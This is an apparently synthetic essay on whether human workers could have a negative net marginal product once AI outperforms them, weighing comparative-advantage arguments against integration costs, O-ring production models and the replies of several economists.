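# Could human workers become a net cost? The negative-marginal-product objection to comparative advantage

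## The comparative-advantage argument and the assumption it makes

The negative-marginal-product objection concerns whether people will still find paid work once artificial intelligence can do every job better than they can. Some economists expect that they will because of comparative advantage, a principle from trade theory which says that a stronger producer gains by leaving some tasks to a weaker one and concentrating on the tasks where its advantage is greatest. Critics can reply that a worker costs an employer more than a wage, because someone has to instruct the worker, wait for them, check their work and fix their mistakes. If these costs exceed the value of the work, the employer is better off without the worker, even if they work for free.

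### How comparative advantage works

A producer has an *absolute advantage* in something if they can make it with fewer resources than another producer. They have a *comparative advantage* if they can make it at a lower *opportunity cost*, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource, such as an hour of work. The economist David Ricardo worked out the difference in 1817. According to Boudreaux's Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Comparative Advantage*, Paul Samuelson chose Ricardo's principle when a mathematician asked him for an economic idea that was universally true but not obvious.

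Boudreaux explains comparative advantage with two people on an island. In a month, Ann can gather 100 bunches of bananas or catch 200 fish, while Bob can gather 50 bunches or catch 50 fish. Ann is better at both, but she gives up two fish for every bunch she gathers and Bob gives up only one, so Bob has the comparative advantage in bananas. If each splits the month evenly between the two tasks, together they produce 75 bunches and 125 fish. If Bob only gathers bananas and Ann spends three quarters of her time fishing and the rest gathering, they produce the same 75 bunches and 150 fish. With the 25 extra fish, both can eat better than before if Ann trades some of her fish for some of Bob's bananas.

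In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applied this reasoning to AI. He granted that AI may someday beat people at every conceivable task, but argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He started from an old textbook example in which a venture capitalist named Marc types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

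Smith then gives a numerical example using one gigaflop of compute (the computing capacity needed to run AI systems) and one hour of a human doctor's time. The AI can use the gigaflop to see a patient, which is worth $1,000, or to do electrical engineering, which is worth $2,000. The doctor produces $200 by seeing the patient, and anything else she could do with the hour is worth much less.

| The AI | The human doctor | Total value |
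|---|---|---|
| sees the patient | does nothing | $1,000 |
| does engineering | does nothing | $2,000 |
| does engineering | sees the patient | $2,200 |

Even though the AI is five times better at medicine, the best arrangement puts it on engineering and the human on the appointment. Using the gigaflop on the patient would earn $1,000 but give up the $2,000 it could earn in engineering. The human's presence raises the total by $200. Economists call that $200 her *marginal product*, which is the change in output from adding one more worker while other inputs stay fixed. It is also the most an employer would pay her for the hour if the wage were the only cost of having her there.

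### Why AI has to be scarce, and scarce in the right way

This argument assumes that only one gigaflop is available, just as Marc hires a secretary only because his hours are limited. Suppose a second gigaflop were free and the engineering job needed only the first. The AI would then do the engineering and see the patient, for a total of $3,000, and the doctor would have no patients.

Readers of the essay told Smith that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith replied that this doesn't matter, because more AI makes the world richer and increases demand for AI. Any given piece of compute therefore always has a valuable use, and its opportunity cost keeps rising instead of falling to zero. That seems right as long as somebody still has to choose how to allocate the compute. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a related result in a formal model. As Fortune (2026) described it, whole lines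 of work may stay unautomated because the compute has better uses.

The scarce resource also has to be what Smith calls a "producer-specific constraint", one that limits AI but not people. Compute qualifies because human brains don't use it, so a shortage holds AI back and leaves people free to work. Energy does not qualify, because people need it too. Smith's cautionary example is the horse, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Motor vehicles still replaced horses, because the urban land under their stables and the human effort spent on their care had more profitable uses.

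So the argument is conditional, and Smith insists on this. In Smith's 2026 repost of the essay he complains that most people took him to be promising plentiful jobs however good AI gets, when he had claimed only that such jobs are possible, and that one reason to expect them would be a constraint on AI that does not apply to humans. He now recommends reading the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centers. (The original is a little bolder than this summary of it. Smith there called the good outcome "possible — perhaps even likely".)

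### What a worker costs besides the wage

A second condition is that handing the human doctor a task costs nothing beyond her wage. Smith's example assumes this without stating it. Her seeing the patient yields $200, and nobody spends any time deciding which patients she can handle, passing her the records, answering her questions or catching a wrong diagnosis.

Textbook examples nearly always work like this because it keeps them simple. On Boudreaux's island, Ann and Bob spend no time or effort arranging or managing their deal. But the whole gain from the deal is 25 fish, which Ann can catch in an eighth of a month, or roughly four days. If finding Bob, haggling with him and sorting out the rotten bananas took her longer than that, the two of them together would be poorer for having cooperated, whatever the exchange rate between bananas and fish. Bob would still have a comparative advantage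 in bananas, because his opportunity cost of a bunch would still be one fish and Ann's would still be two.

The same arithmetic applies to the doctor. Suppose the AI has to divert compute from engineering to oversee her. If this takes more than a tenth of a gigaflop, which is worth $200 of engineering, the total falls below the $2,000 that the AI would have produced alone. This is awkward for Smith's argument, which relies on compute being valuable, because the more valuable an hour of AI work becomes, the more value is lost when part of that hour goes to overseeing a person.

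Such costs are *integration costs*, the costs of fitting a worker into production through instruction, coordination, supervision, waiting and correcting errors. A worker's *net marginal product* is their marginal product minus all the costs of using them except the wage. When integration costs are zero, net marginal product equals marginal product, and the standard reassurance holds. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage*, a teaching page with the same title as Boudreaux's entry, gives the reassurance in its most general form, that even people who are worse at every task "still have something valuable to offer". This may well be true of everybody before integration costs are subtracted, but it could be false of some people afterwards, so it has to be checked case by case.

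Trade can also fail completely for this reason. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of humans offering mosquitoes stored blood in return for no more bites. Both species would gain a great deal, but the deal never happens because nobody can explain it to a mosquito or make one keep to it. Human workers are far easier to deal with, but the example shows that a gain from trade can exist even when nobody can collect it at a reasonable price. Smith's horses also fit here, because part of what made them uneconomic was the human labor of looking after them, which is closer to an integration cost than to competition over a resource.

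The time spent on handovers between people and AI can make it inefficient to give each task to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. When AI runs several steps in a row, a worker checks only the final output, so giving a middle step to a person adds a checkpoint. In the paper's three-step example, people have the comparative advantage in the first two steps. Following comparative advantage takes 35.4 units of a worker's time: 25 on the first step, 6 on the second, and about 4.4 on instructing the AI and checking its work on the third. Letting the AI run all three steps, with one check at the end and a fresh attempt whenever the run fails, takes 15.6, even though the AI gets the middle step right only three times in ten. The extra checkpoint is a large part of the reason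 for the difference. The model concerns who should do which step, and a human still makes the last check, so nobody in it has a negative product.

### The objection in premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. AI can do every task at least as well as any person can.
2. Using a person in production takes resources beyond the wage, namely the integration costs.
3. For some people, in every job open to them, the integration costs are larger than their marginal product, so their net marginal product is negative.
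4. An employer gains from hiring someone only if that person's net marginal product is larger than the wage.
5. So employers will not hire these people at any wage of zero or more, whatever their comparative advantage is.

Smith grants the first premise for the sake of argument. It rules out the possibility that people keep some skill AI lacks, since such a skill could be worth almost any amount of supervision. The second premise is hard to dispute for anyone who has trained a new colleague, and the fourth is ordinary economics. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, a demanding empirical claim that some people would be a net cost everywhere they could work, not just in one firm. The premise doesn't specify whether "some" means a handful of people or nearly everyone, which would lead to very different futures.

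Two older ideas in economics support the objection. One is Tyler Cowen's "zero marginal product workers", whose output does not cover the cost of training, employing and insuring them. The other is Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, in which one weak step lowers the value of the whole product. In the talk *Human life in a post-AGI world*, however, Cowen mentions comparative advantage as a reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment from AI, and expects people to have more leisure instead.

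### Two objections that sound similar

Critics of Smith more often complain that there may be jobs for everyone, but at wages nobody can live on. The economist Daniel Susskind accepts the comparative-advantage argument. In *What will remain for people to do*, he argues that even when machines are better at everything, it is inefficient to leave labor idle, "a waste of a factor". (His example is Lionel Messi, who should not give up football even if he is also the world's fastest knitter.) But he warns that we can't infer from this how much demand there will be for the remaining tasks, or whether they will pay enough to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, an essay on the same debate, similarly objects to using a correct statement about production to predict how well off people will be. Smith concedes part of this, citing a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which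 wages collapse suddenly, though not all the way, when machines take over the last task. In all these cases, employers still want the worker but won't pay much.

The other complaint is that AI may outbid people for things both need. The blogger Steve Newman raised it with Smith by email between 21 and 28 March 2024 and published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on feeding, clothing and housing inefficient human workers, when the same resources could go into chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the electricity that keeps people's lights on could power the construction sites. Newman accepted that compute is limited at any given moment, but argued that the best long-run investment is to turn more energy into more compute.

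Smith did not really dispute this. He replied that comparative advantage needs a producer-specific constraint, that whether one will last depends on the technology, and that a government worried about it needs only one rule, a limit on the energy that goes to data centers. The two then agreed on four points. If there is a natural limit on making more AI, there should be plenty of work for people. An artificial limit would have the same effect. Without either limit, a state could share out the wealth, for instance by nationalizing natural resources, and people would not need jobs. If none of these things happens, a potentially large part of the population faces ruin. Smith added that the last point applies only if AI replaces human skills across the board. Newman said he did not expect any serious natural limit.

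The two men never discuss integration costs in these emails, and the remedy they settled on would not obviously address them. A cap on data centers keeps energy and land affordable for people, but it also makes compute scarcer and more expensive, including the compute used to instruct and check a human worker.

### Why the sign matters

If it costs $150 to fit in the doctor, whose hour of work is worth $200, her net marginal product is $50. That may be a miserable wage for a doctor, but hiring her at any wage below $50 leaves the employer better off. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, another LessWrong post, describes how the wage in an efficient labor market drops until the job suits both sides. She may still turn down the offer if she prefers unemployment benefits or free time.

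Now let the integration costs be $260. Her net marginal product is minus $60. At a wage of $50 the employer loses $110 an hour, and at a wage of zero the employer still loses $60. Cutting her wage to zero can't remove that $60 loss, because it does not come from her pay. The employer breaks even only if she pays $60 to work the hour. People sometimes accept terms like that. An apprentice may pay for a place, or work for nothing while being more trouble than help, because the training raises what they can earn later. But if AI stays ahead at everything for good, and integration costs stay the same, she can't expect higher earnings later to make up for what she paid.

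The sign of the doctor's net product also affects which government policies make sense. If it is $50 an hour, topping up her wage gives her a decent income and the economy gains the $50. If it is minus $60, a large enough subsidy would still get her hired, but each hour she worked would leave the economy $60 poorer than if the government had sent her the money and let her stay at home.

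## The case that a person can subtract value

Critics of Smith have mostly used analogies to argue that a worker can be a loss even at a wage of zero. Steve Newman came closer than most to saying it directly. Before he exchanged emails with Smith in 2024, he listed "lower quality work" and "transactional overhead" on his blog among the holes in the comparative-advantage argument. A reader answered with Smith's point about opportunity cost, which would make people much cheaper to use than AI. That reply is decent on quality, since an employer who is short of AI may well settle for worse work from a person, but it is weak on overhead, because any overhead that takes up AI time gets more expensive too.

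### The child, the gorilla and the chimpanzee

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares future workers to a moody seven-year-old. No office or high-tech factory would hire the boy, and most would pay good money to keep him out, because he would only mess things up. Even if he could legally start a company, it would never grow beyond a lemonade stand, because he would be competing with adults. Byrnes expects all humans to be in this position once advanced autonomous AIs exist, if humans survive at all.

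One critic objected that children used to work. In the 18th century, American farm families gave five-year-olds chores and sent spare children to other households as maids or plowboys. The critic argued that law and custom keep children out of work today, and that a seven-year-old could still stock shelves. Byrnes granted that a small artisanal candy shop might find the boy useful but doubted that a modern jelly bean factory would. That seems right, and it makes the claim more precise. Whether a child adds or subtracts value depends on the workplace, and he becomes more of a liability as the machinery around him gets more complex.

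Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, before Smith's essay appeared. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, remarked that firms like OpenAI could hire mediocre people for menial tasks and free up their best staff, but don't. Shulman answered with self-driving cars. If a car has ten or a hundred times the accident rate of a human driver, the cost of insuring it far exceeds what the owner saves on the driver's pay. He then applied the same reasoning to people in an economy run by AI and robots. He compared employing them to letting a gorilla wander around a china shop, even if it has learned to pick up a box, most of the time, for a banana. A person can still lift a box, but nobody would want one in a clean room, because people shed skin cells and need air to breathe. The tools and materials they use would also produce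 more if robots used them.

The gorilla works for almost nothing and is already trained, so the only reason not to employ it is the china it would break. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* gives a different example, which it credits to Shulman, in which communicating with chimpanzees and training them costs more than their work would be worth. But the post raises this while defending comparative advantage, and adds that covering such costs is much easier than outperforming AI at something.

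Unlike these animals and children, most adults can read a manual, and can recognize when a task is beyond them and ask for help. That difference might not matter to a sufficiently capable AI, but such an AI would presumably also be much better at explaining a job to us than we are at explaining one to a chimpanzee. The analogies make a negative product easy to imagine, but they don't show how common it would be.

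### Cowen's zero marginal product workers

After the financial crisis of 2008, economists argued over whether ordinary adults can be worth nothing to an employer. In July 2010 Tyler Cowen pointed out that the US was producing as much as it had before the crisis, but with fewer workers. His first guess was that the laid-off workers had been adding nothing to output.

The economist Scott Sumner (2011), in *How plausible is the zero marginal product of workers hypothesis?*, checked this against the figures. Between early 2008 and the third quarter of 2010, employment fell by about 5% and output by about 0.7%. But productivity normally grows by about 2% a year, or roughly 5% over the period. Output should therefore have risen by about 5% if the people who lost their jobs had been adding nothing, and stayed flat if they had been as productive as everyone else. The small fall would suggest that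 firms had fired their best people, but Sumner thought the laid-off workers were probably less skilled than average. He argued that concluding they had added nothing requires assuming that technological progress more or less stopped in 2008.

Some of his readers replied that firms in a slump first cut research, marketing and customer support, which hurts sales only later. Workers cut from those departments would look useless in the short run even though they were not. Sumner answered that the figures did not make the workers look useless even in the short run.

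Another economist, Bryan Caplan (2011), objected that if a worker has a positive marginal product, some wage is always low enough to make hiring them profitable. This is true of marginal product, but Cowen and his co-author Jayme Lemke had defined ZMP workers by what is left after the costs of training, employing and insuring them. One of Caplan's readers took "employing" to include wages, in which case the definition covers anyone who isn't worth the going rate, and a pay cut could get many of them hired. Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib (2011), gave a clearer definition, under which a ZMP worker produces too little to justify "the expense of hiring and the cost of supervising" and so has a net marginal product of zero or less.

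Caplan also disputed the cause. A Keynesian can also believe that the unemployed have a zero product, but blames weak demand, which eventually recovers. Caplan thought that a 5–10% fall in real labor costs would rapidly bring unemployment down to 4%. Cowen replied that he had always considered the problem partly due to the slump and partly structural. In a later exchange on Econlib, he added that the trouble is often bad morale, as with a prima donna who sabotages production unless they get $120,000 a year and the best office. Caplan agreed that some people are ZMP workers, but doubted that their share of healthy adults had risen much since unemployment was last at 5%. Kling also found such a rise over three years implausible, but thought the Internet might have made many workers ZMP over fifteen years.

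US unemployment had fallen to about 3.5% by the end of 2019, even though the Internet was still in wide use. Some people who lost their jobs in the crisis had retired or stopped looking for work, so the low rate doesn't settle the argument, but it fits Caplan's account better than the claim that a large class of people had become permanently unemployable.

In this episode, even a critic like Caplan accepted that some people have no positive product, and disputed only how many. But the employers were ordinary firms in a slump, so the episode does not test what happens when machines do everything better. The AI objection also requires a stronger claim than Cowen's. Cowen said in the exchange with Caplan that no one thinks a worker has zero marginal product in all possible circumstances. The objection's third premise is that some people will not be worth employing in any job anywhere.

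### Where the costs come from

Another of Sumner's readers wrote that anyone who has held a real job knows that marginal product is often negative. As evidence, the reader pointed to college students competing for internships. If a wage of zero made labor free, a firm could take every applicant for an unpaid internship. Firms turn applicants away because each intern needs somebody's attention.

Some of that attention goes into instruction. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman notes that every child has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a new chip can run an equally capable copy of an existing AI. A firm can therefore train an AI once and spread the cost over every copy, but it has to train each person separately. Instruction could also get much cheaper. Shulman expects a period in which robots are scarce and AIs coach untrained workers through a smartphone and a headset, which could make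 people on very low wages "super productive". He thinks human hands lose their value only later, when there are nearly as many robots as people and the robots work around the clock. On his account, then, AI makes people easier to employ before the gorilla comparison applies to them.

Cowen told Caplan that firms could usefully employ more workers if they had more skilled supervisors, and Caplan agreed. AI could supply that supervision in bulk if the compute had no better use.

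Coordination costs arise even when everyone is competent. Sumner's reader mentions burger cooks tripping over one another and the programmers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. They also describe a farm that hires extra pickers and clears its berry field in hours instead of weeks, but the fruit melts in the sun because the processing plant can't keep up. Shulman gives a domestic example in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. One nanny cannot look after a child day and night, so parents who want constant care need several nannies, who must keep one another informed about the child, whereas a single robot would need no handovers.

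Waiting for people can also reduce output. The summary of the same interview describes companies run entirely by AIs gradually driving companies that rely on human decisions out of business, because the AI-run companies are so much faster and cheaper. Shulman has elsewhere considered AI researchers that run a hundred times as fast as people. At that speed, an AI that waits ten minutes for a human answer loses as much working time as a person puts in over two full days. An AI with other work can do it while it waits, so the delay matters mainly when everything else depends on the answer. That makes approving decisions one of the jobs where a person would reduce output most, though it is also the job many people would most like to keep.

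The remaining cost is errors, and for these economics has a well-known model.

### Kremer's O-ring production function

An O-ring is a rubber seal. The failure of one destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although millions of other parts had worked. Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993, and the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have since adapted the theory to automation. Kremer's production function is

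y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here y is expected output and n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each. The quality of the worker on task i is qᵢ, the share of the product's full value left after that worker's step. A quality of 0.95 can mean the worker ruins one product in twenty or takes 5% off the value of every product. The amount of capital is k, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to it. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes.

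Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't make up for a bad worker by hiring a second one. This makes Newman's remark about lower quality precise. In Smith's example, a doctor who is a fifth as productive as the AI only sees fewer patients or helps them less, whereas in an O-ring process, one person who does their step a fifth as well removes four fifths of the value of everyone's work.

The multiplication also explains why good workers end up together. Suppose there are two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5, and each product takes two steps. If the firm pairs workers of equal quality, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. Two mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, for a total of 0.90. Sorting always produces more, because for two different qualities a and b, a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)². A firm full of excellent workers therefore gains the most from hiring another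 excellent one and will outbid all other firms for them.

In Kremer's model, the product is worthless if any step is left undone, so even a bad worker is better than none, and nobody has a negative marginal product in the simple sense. A person subtracts value only by doing a step that something better could have done.

### A worked example

The made-up numbers below show how this could happen with AI. Assume, as Smith does, that the amount of AI capacity is fixed, and set it at 1,000 units. A product has n steps, and each step that an AI performs uses one unit. AI quality is 0.99 and human quality is 0.90. A person who takes over one step in every product frees one unit of AI per product. The firm uses the freed units to make more products, but each product is a little worse.

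| Arrangement | Products made | Share of full value left in each | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, AI does all | 100.0 | 90.4% | 90.4 |
| 10 steps, a person does one | 111.1 | 82.2% | 91.4 |
| 10 steps, a person does one and uses 0.2 units of AI time | 108.7 | 82.2% | 89.4 |
| 100 steps, AI does all | 10.0 | 36.6% | 3.66 |
| 100 steps, a person does one | 10.1 | 33.3% | 3.36 |

Bringing in people multiplies total output by n/(n − 1) × 0.90/0.99, which is a gain of 1% with 10 steps and a loss of 8% with 100. The break-even point is exactly 11 steps. The person's work is no worse in the longer process, but the AI unit they free is only a hundredth of what goes into a product, while their mistakes still take about 9% off the product's whole value. In a process of 100 steps, a person would need a quality of just over 0.98 to be worth including.

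The third row adds integration costs. If supervising and waiting for the person takes up 0.2 of an AI unit per product, the 1% gain becomes a 1.2% loss. Anything above about 0.09 of a unit is enough to cause a loss. Better AI matters less than one might expect, since even a flawless AI would only bring the 10-step gain down to zero.

The example favors human workers in one respect, because it counts only AI time. To get the 1% gain, the firm makes 111 products instead of 100 and needs 11% more materials. If the materials for one product cost more than about 8% of its full value, the gain disappears. Shulman likewise objected that partial automation uses the other resources less efficiently.

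The example is also harsh because it assumes that nobody catches the person's mistakes. If the AI could inspect each human step before going on, and redo the one in ten that went wrong, the person would add value in both the short and the long process, unless inspecting the step took about as much AI time as doing it. Errors in typing or arithmetic are easy to find, but a skin cell on a silicon wafer may go unnoticed until the chip fails. So the O-ring argument is strong for long processes whose faults stay hidden, and weak for work that is easy to check.

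### People working without AI

Kremer's sorting result raises a difficulty for the objection. If mixed teams waste the talent of their best members, weak workers should end up with other weak workers. That would keep people out of the AIs' factories without leaving them idle. Ten people of quality 0.90 working on a ten-step product would keep 35% of its full value, compared with 90% for the AIs. On a product with a single step, they would keep 90%. People would do simple things with and for one another and still produce something of value, like the seven-year-old at his lemonade stand.

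In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives a reason to doubt that such an economy would last, using the example of parents who prefer a human nanny. If incomes are roughly equal, they must work about an hour to pay for an hour of a nanny's time. Few would spend their days and nights minding other people's children to buy care that is worse than what a robot offers for almost nothing. This is persuasive if robots are that cheap, but Smith assumes they are not.

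Shulman said on the podcast that the resources supporting a human worker would produce more alongside AI and robots. Even a lemonade stand needs lemons and a street corner. If an AI firm would pay more for these than the stand can earn from them, the stand also runs at a loss before paying any wages. The objection then becomes Newman's argument about land and energy rather than one about supervision or mistakes, and a cap on data centers might answer it after all.

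## Economists' replies and how far they reach

### Work outside the AI firms

If the best firms won't hire someone, a less demanding employer may, and the pay need not be much worse. Garett Jones (2013), in *The O-ring sector and the Foolproof sector*, arrived at this idea while trying to explain why countries whose people do well on math and science tests are far richer than others, yet immigrants from those countries earn only modestly more than other immigrants in the US. Jones proposes that every economy has two kinds of jobs. In O-ring jobs, such as making microchips, workers' qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model. In "Foolproof" jobs, such as gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting, they add up, so two mediocre gardeners can do the work of one excellent gardener.

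Suppose skilled workers have a quality of 1 and unskilled workers 0.9. In an O-ring process with two steps, a pair of unskilled workers produces 81% as much as a skilled pair, and the gap widens with each further step. In a Foolproof job such as gardening, an unskilled worker produces and earns 90% as much as a skilled one. The unskilled workers therefore all take Foolproof jobs. Some skilled workers join them, until the skilled wage in those jobs falls to what O-ring firms pay. An unskilled gardener whom an O-ring firm such as a chip factory would never hire still gains from the factory's productivity, because the factory's wages set the going rate for gardeners.

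A person can therefore have a negative marginal product in the chip factory and a positive one in the garden, so a negative product in one job is not enough to establish the objection's third premise.

The model is less comforting if AI takes the role of the skilled workers. If AI works in both sectors and a person gardens a fifth as well as an AI with a robot body, the person earns a fifth of what the AI earns. The person would earn $20 an hour if the AI earns $100, but only 20 cents if cheap copies have pushed the AI's hourly earnings down to $1. Labor in the Foolproof sector also has diminishing returns. If labor receives two thirds of the sector's income, a thousandfold increase in the effective labor force cuts the wage per unit of labor to a tenth of what it was.

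Jones also assumes full employment instead of deriving it. In the model, everyone works whatever the wage, and an extra gardener never costs more than they add. The share of income that doesn't go to labor may go to land. Separate work is most vulnerable there because, as Newman warned, AI firms may outbid people for land and energy. If a data center replaces a field, a tenant farmer loses their living, while a farmer who owns the field can stop working and collect the rent.

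People working outside the AI economy would also need buyers. They could cut one another's hair and grow one another's food, but to buy medicines or machinery from the AI firms, they would need to offer something those firms or their owners want.

### Covering costs instead of beating AI

Another reply is that covering integration costs is a much lower bar than beating AI. The LessWrong post that credits Shulman with the chimpanzee example concludes from this that human employment could survive automation much better than people tend to imagine. It also points out that the most capable models may be expensive to run, because they use so much compute thinking about each query. A person could then be the cheaper choice even for work the AI does better. (The post concedes that running a model of any given ability generally gets cheaper over time.)

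David Oks, who has argued that ordinary people need not worry about losing their jobs to AI, sets the same low standard for human work. In a passage quoted in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, he writes that labor substitution depends on comparative advantage, and that the question is whether adding a human can improve on what AI produces alone. But a person can have a comparative advantage and still lower total output, as Bob could on the island. According to the objection, some people will fail the test that Oks uses to defend human work.

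Oks expects human workers to remain a net benefit for now, because organizations are full of human bottlenecks and a process can go no faster than its least efficient part. This is a good reason to expect existing companies to change slowly. In the longer run, those bottlenecks could make human workers a disadvantage, since a new company without such bottlenecks could outcompete existing ones.

The bar depends partly on how well AI and people can communicate. *We Don't Trade with Ants*, by Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, responds to the common remark that a powerful AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Grace argues that ants have plenty to offer. A million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, so we could perhaps hire a colony to clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 worth of sugar. Ants could also clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings.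 We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI can talk to us, so this obstacle will not apply.

That removes most or all of the chimpanzee problem. But Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, and that at some point people may have no such skills to offer AI. We would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. In Grace's simplest example of a trade, people put a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for the ants leaving the house. Similarly, an employer might gladly pay a worker with a negative product to leave.

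### Deming's defense and the cost of trading tasks

The economist David Deming, dean of Harvard College, devoted a 2026 episode of his podcast *The Context Window* to arguing that even superintelligence would not end human work. He relies on comparative advantage. But in the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming*, he also doubts that AI will be better than people at everything, because people do so many different things.

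The podcast's worked example draws on a model that Deming published in 2017, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*. Two workers share a job made up of many tasks. Each concentrates on the tasks where they have the comparative advantage, and they trade the results. Every trade loses some of its value in coordination, and only a fraction S* survives. This fraction is one worker's social skill multiplied by the other's, with each skill between 0 and 1. A second number, θ, measures how much the workers' relative strengths vary from task to task. The share of tasks they don't trade is

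−ln S* / θ

When θ is 1, one worker's relative strength is about seven times as great at one end of the range of tasks as at the other. If two thirds of the value survives, the workers keep 41% of the tasks to themselves when θ is 1 and 20% when θ is 2. If the formula gives more than 1, each worker does better alone. With θ at 1, this happens when less than 37% of the value survives.

The formula supports Deming's optimism in one way. It has no term for how much better one worker is overall, so a partner's vast superiority is not in itself a reason to stop trading. But if AI is better at everything by the same factor, θ is zero and neither side gains from trade, however well they cooperate.

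The formula also limits Grace's point. An AI that communicates perfectly has a social skill of 1, which leaves S* equal to the person's own skill. If half the value of a trade is lost because the person misunderstands, forgets or takes too long, improving the AI cannot recover that loss in this model. Trade would then be worthwhile only if θ were above 0.69.

The paper concerns human colleagues, and Deming did not design its model to find negative marginal products. In it, a worker who is too costly to trade with works alone, which brings the argument back to Jones's garden. Deming names the economist Tom Cunningham as his "friendly adversary" on whether comparative advantage still holds when AI is free and can be copied endlessly.

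### Scarce compute and abundant compute

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) works out both cases, building on a framework by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs. Work consists of solving problems, each worth 1 when solved. A person with knowledge z solves a fraction z of the problems they meet and can take the rest to someone who knows more. Attempting a whole problem would take the helper 1 unit of time, and each request takes h units, where h is between 0 and 1. The AI's knowledge is z_AI.

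When compute is scarce, there are more problems than it can handle. Problems are therefore free, and a unit of compute earns z_AI, which is what it would produce alone. Suppose the AI solves 90% of problems, a worker solves 50%, and h is 0.2. With the AI's help, the worker gets 90% of her problems solved. She asks for help half the time, so she uses 0.1 units of compute per problem, which would have earned 0.09 elsewhere. That leaves 0.81 for her wage, compared with the 0.50 she could earn alone. In general, when AI knows more than everyone, the wage of a worker it helps is

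w = z_AI × [1 − h × (1 − z)]

Garicano likens compute to fuel and says that people earn their pay through "fuel efficiency". The more problems a worker solves herself, the less compute she uses.

In a glut, there is more compute than there are problems, and the AI can work without humans. Some compute sits idle, so its price falls to zero. Problems are now scarce, and each costs 0.90, which is what an AI could make from it. The worker can still get 90% of her problems solved with free help, but the entire 0.90 goes to whoever owns the problem. Working alone, she would make only 0.50 from a problem worth 0.90, a loss of 0.40. Her product is negative even though nobody supervises her, because she uses up a problem from which an AI would make more. In Garicano's model, everyone who knows less than the AI is unemployed in a glut.

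The outcome is different if every problem still requires a person for judgment, accountability or a physical act. Human time then becomes the bottleneck, and all income goes to labor. Garicano gives the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them, but demand for them and their wages have since reached record highs because liability and messy real cases keep a person involved.

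Garicano also lets entrepreneurs create new problems for AI to work on, at a cost C each. This "packaging cost" covers specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for, which makes it much like an integration cost for AI. As long as C is below z_AI, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again. For the same worker, the model gives these results:

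| Situation | Price of compute | Price of a problem | Wage with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems are plentiful and free | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A new problem costs 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| A new problem costs 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| A new problem costs 0.90 or more, with a compute glut | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Garicano concludes that human workers become obsolete, as horses did, only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available opportunities, and new opportunities are too expensive to create. But the third row shows that wages can become very low before all three conditions hold. Garicano also assumes that C stays constant however many problems entrepreneurs create. If each new problem requires more land, energy or customers' attention than the last, C could rise toward z_AI as compute grows.

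The assumption that matters most for the objection is that h is below 1. Under this assumption, helping a person never takes the AI longer than doing the whole problem itself, so a worker can't use more compute than she saves. If explaining an answer took the AI two and a half times as long as attempting the problem, the bracket in the wage formula would equal −0.25, and she would subtract value from the AI's work. People face the same situation when they redo a colleague's work because explaining the mistake would take longer. If problems were free, she could still earn 0.50 working alone. Scarce compute therefore protects her mainly by leaving problems for her to work on, and it doesn't guarantee that an AI firm would want her help.

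### When one step is left for people

Automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas notes that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of a recipe's steps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs by multiplying the qualities of the tasks, as Kremer does, and gives a worker a fixed amount of time to divide among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

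An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A worker has ten hours for five steps, and spending t hours on a step gives it a quality of t/(t + 1). If the worker spends two hours on each step, each has a quality of two thirds, and the product keeps only 13% of its full value. A machine then learns the steps one by one, doing each with a quality of 0.95.

| Steps the machine can do | Value with the person | Value without the person | What the person adds |
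|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Four | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| All five, but the person keeps one | 0.74 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

Up to the fourth step, each advance in automation makes the worker more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb therefore warn that indexes that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate job losses. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, cites the paper as further evidence that labor's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

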